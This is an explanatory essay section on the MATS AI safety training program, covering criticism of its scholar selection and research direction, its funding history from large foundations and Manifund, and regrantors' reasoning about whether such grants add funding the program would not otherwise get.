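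Finally, MATS worried that scholars might defer too much to their mentors and stop questioning important assumptions. One month into the in-person program, each scholar must write a research plan that names the threat the project addresses, explains how the research would help, and sets deadlines. MATS mixes scholars of different mentors in its housing and discussion groups, invites speakers who disagree with one another, and tells scholars to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' views. Several scholars have switched mentors partway through. In an earlier reply to an open letter, MATS wrote that its staff gave scholars research advice separately from their mentors and that it planned workshops on originality.

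These measures work against MATS's answer to the selection problem. Mentors who choose their own scholars will tend to pick people who already share their interests, and a research plan written a month into the program won't change that. The problem can also affect the whole field if many mentors favor the same topic. One researcher recalled that between a third and a half of the projects in winter 2023–24 were in mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's field. The researcher thought the field would be worse off today if MATS had kept steering strong engineers into interpretability who lacked the skills to judge how useful the work was. MATS later moved away from that concentration, which raised the researcher's opinion of the program. Hume and Nanda both came from interpretability, so they knew MATS best in the area where this critic thought it was doing too much.

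### Criticism from outside

In 2025 a former scholar who had attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs criticized the kind of people MATS recruits. Mentor feedback and coding-test scores suggested that scholars were getting much better, but the former scholar guessed that quality had slipped slightly between the two programs. They thought most participants were very concerned about existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, but put the share closer to 55 percent than 80. Oliver Habryka, who was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, went further and claimed that half the participants couldn't really explain at the end of a program why AI might be an existential risk. Both numbers are personal impressions, and they are better evidence of what MATS selects for than of the quality of scholars' research.

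The former scholar also thought MATS had no real research direction and might do better with a strong researcher in charge. They imagined that someone as opinionated as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would probably remove 80 percent of the mentors and shrink the program to 10 to 20 people. The former scholar wasn't sure this would work, and another commenter was pretty sure it wouldn't. Putting one researcher in charge would also make the deference problem worse, because every project would depend on that person's view of the field.

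One commenter defended the emphasis on technical skill, arguing that senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out and people can build useful tools for alignment research even if they are not worried about extinction. The critics answered that MATS has no influence over scholars once they leave, so it should select for motivation. Otherwise, they argued, people might do good research at MATS and then take jobs making AI systems more powerful at a company such as OpenAI.

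The commenter who had defended technical skill later partly agreed with the critics, accepting that mentors may care mostly about finishing the current project. The commenter suggested that MATS could counter this by also looking for people likely to reduce risk over a whole career, and that it probably has enough applicants to do so without giving up much technical skill. This concession is sensible, although applicants can easily fake motivation.

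MATS lists jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its alumni's successes, without saying which of these alumni work on safety. In its premortem, MATS argued that new organizations should have competent safety researchers early. That is a good reason to welcome alumni joining safety teams, but it doesn't apply to those who do other work at these companies.

An earlier criticism dates from 2024, when MATS had interviewed 31 researchers, funders and leaders of organizations for a study of which skills AI safety teams wanted. A reader objected that if the field is heading in a poor direction, MATS shouldn't aim to meet the needs of existing teams. The reader imagined a field with 10,000 people in interpretability and 10 in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. Most of the jobs, money and concrete project ideas would be in interpretability, and most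 researchers would call it the most promising direction, but none of that would show that interpretability needed more people. The reader wanted MATS to argue publicly for neglected work, but accepted that its dependence on funders made this difficult.

Kidd replied that he alone couldn't speak for MATS and that the organization was reviewing its priorities before its winter 2024–25 program. In the meantime, he had posted requests for proposals on his own Manifund profile. He could use a regranting budget to support neglected work without changing MATS, but this didn't settle what MATS should do.

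### The Manifund money beside the large grants

MATS already had large funders when Kidd posted his request. Bergal's *April 2023* (2023) reported a $316,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, more than MATS later raised on Manifund in total. The table lists this grant and some of the larger ones, including those in Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024).

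| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | $316,000 | The scholar program |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | Good Ventures | $732,631 | The scholar program |
| May 2024 | Good Ventures | $2,381,609 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
| June 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $3,382,029 | Summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 |
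| May 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $23,648,000 | Two years of general support |

The two 2024 awards went to different recipients, the nonprofit AI Safety Support and MATS itself, so they appear to be separate and total $5.76 million. MATS's list of donations supports the May 2025 figure, which had failed a source check on Longterm Wiki. In July 2025 MATS received $11,823,980 from Coefficient Giving, within $20 of half the reported grant.

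The $290,000 from Manifund equals 1.2 percent of that two-year grant, but MATS was much smaller when most of the money arrived. The first batch of donations was large enough to make a visible difference to one cohort. By 2025, Manifund's share had fallen to about 0.05 percent ($10,400) of the cash donations MATS lists for that year, while Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures supplied about 96 percent.

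Kidd told donors that it was very important for MATS to keep seeking money from diverse sources, because this allowed larger programs "with further research diversity". Donations allow a larger program if they add to other funding rather than replace it, but they diversify the research only if small donors pay for work that the main funder wouldn't support. This is plausible, because Kidd wrote elsewhere that large funders had moved away from interpretability and agent foundations. But he didn't say that Manifund donations had paid for scholars in those areas, and they covered only a few places per cohort.

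It is hardest to tell whether the 2024 money was additional. Early that year, Kidd expected to raise less than MATS's ideal summer program would cost, and he asked Manifund donors to help. He later announced that the summer program needed no more money and directed donors to winter 2024–25 instead. The large awards of May and June 2024 covered both programs.

The $81,040 that came through Manifund in the first half of 2024 may therefore have had little effect on the number of scholars. If Open Philanthropy covers whatever MATS's budget still lacks, an $80,000 gift lets it give MATS $80,000 less and spend that money on something else, and the cohort stays the same size. If Open Philanthropy decides on a fixed sum first, MATS can use the gift to fund about three more scholars. This doubt applies less to Hume's grant, because Kidd implied in the 2024 appeal that the previous winter's program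 had also raised less than MATS wanted.

In his 2026 appeal, Kidd called MATS "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but said it wanted to add a fall fellowship, expand the summer and winter programs from 100 to 120 fellows each, and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. At his price per fellow, the 40 extra summer and winter places alone would cost about $1.6 million. MATS can clearly use more money, but Coefficient Giving might pay for the same expansion if other donors didn't.

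### Manifund's view of such grants

When Manifund announced its 2025 regrantors, it described Hubinger's grant to MATS as "less exciting to us than grants to his own MATS mentees", who had less money and were less visible. It advised regrantors to make grants that are small, fast and local, where "local" means that they draw on a regrantor's own network and that large funders don't already know about them. It reasoned that Open Philanthropy should already know about any organization that has raised more than $1 million, and that Manifund's donors don't want merely to replace Open Philanthropy's money. It also told regrantors not to overthink this, because Open Philanthropy sometimes lacks information, worries about its reputation or is wrong.

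The same objection applies to Hume's grant, which was probably much larger than Hubinger's. His knowledge of Hobbhahn's influence at Anthropic was local in Manifund's sense, but Open Philanthropy had been funding MATS since 2022 and didn't need a regrantor to discover the program.

A longer review from 2025, Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, supports this but doesn't judge the MATS grants. It discusses three grants that weren't good fits for regranting, and mentions MATS only as the program where Hubinger had mentored Hoogland. Austin Chen added that the weaker fits tended to be regrants of $100,000 or more from a single, extraordinarily busy regrantor to an established organization with plenty of money. Hume's grant matches most of this description, although Hubinger also gave to MATS. Chen compared such grants to topping up a company that has already raised a large investment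 round, since everyone already knows the organization is good and other funders learn little from the grant.

Chen did not treat the pattern as a rule. He wrote that established organizations can sometimes use an extra dollar better than new ones, and that busy regrantors are often busy because they are competent. The first point is the best defense of Hume's choice, because MATS already had staff, mentors and far more applicants than places, so it could quickly use more money to take on more scholars.

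Manifund applied a similar standard to its own successes in 2026. It called the Apollo grants less exciting than some others because larger funders had already backed Apollo, and it didn't include MATS among its six top hits. Similarly, in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd called his own donation "not very counterfactual" because PIBBSS already had a large budget and a track record.

Abramovitch's preferences would also count against many training programs. He wrote on his profile that he would much rather fund direct work, such as detecting deception in AI systems, than people who want to build skills for AI safety research or organizations that teach independent researchers. He wasn't writing about MATS, and he evidently saw some value in it. When he gave $8,500 to a researcher who had no mentor, he said he expected the grant to launch the researcher into "something like MATS".

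His comments on other projects support both sides of the funding question. When he supported a journalism organization, he objected to charities trying very hard to raise money outside Open Philanthropy, which he considered a sort of tragedy of the commons. That conflicts with Kidd's case for diverse funding. But when he looked at an animal charity, he complained that donors put too much into starting new charities and too little into expanding the ones that work, which favors established programs like MATS.

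### Where regrantors gave later

None of the 146 regrants in Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, went to the MATS program. Regrantors did support other training programs, including Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers in many countries and received $100,000 from Richard Ngo, and PIBBSS, which received $25,000 from Gavin Leech. Several regrantors mentioned that a project had trouble raising money elsewhere. Nanda, for example, gave $60,000 to a blogging fellowship that he thought existing funders had missed. MATS doesn't have that difficulty, so the lack of regrants isn't evidence that regrantors thought poorly of it. At $40,800 per fellow, a budget of $100,000 would also have added only two or three people to a cohort of 100.

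In Manifund's *MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning*, Nanda explained that he was paying two of his own MATS scholars for two months of work each, at MATS's usual rates, while the main program wasn't funding them. The total was $19,200, or $4,800 per scholar per month. They were working on a paper about subliminal learning, in which one AI model picks up traits from another through training data that seems unrelated to those traits.

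Nanda acknowledged an obvious conflict of interest because he had supervised the paper. He wasn't too worried, since he didn't profit financially and set a noticeably higher bar for mentoring people than for funding them. The grant closely follows Manifund's advice, since it was small and Nanda knew the scholars and their work firsthand. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* praises him for finding grants through the early-career researchers he mentors.
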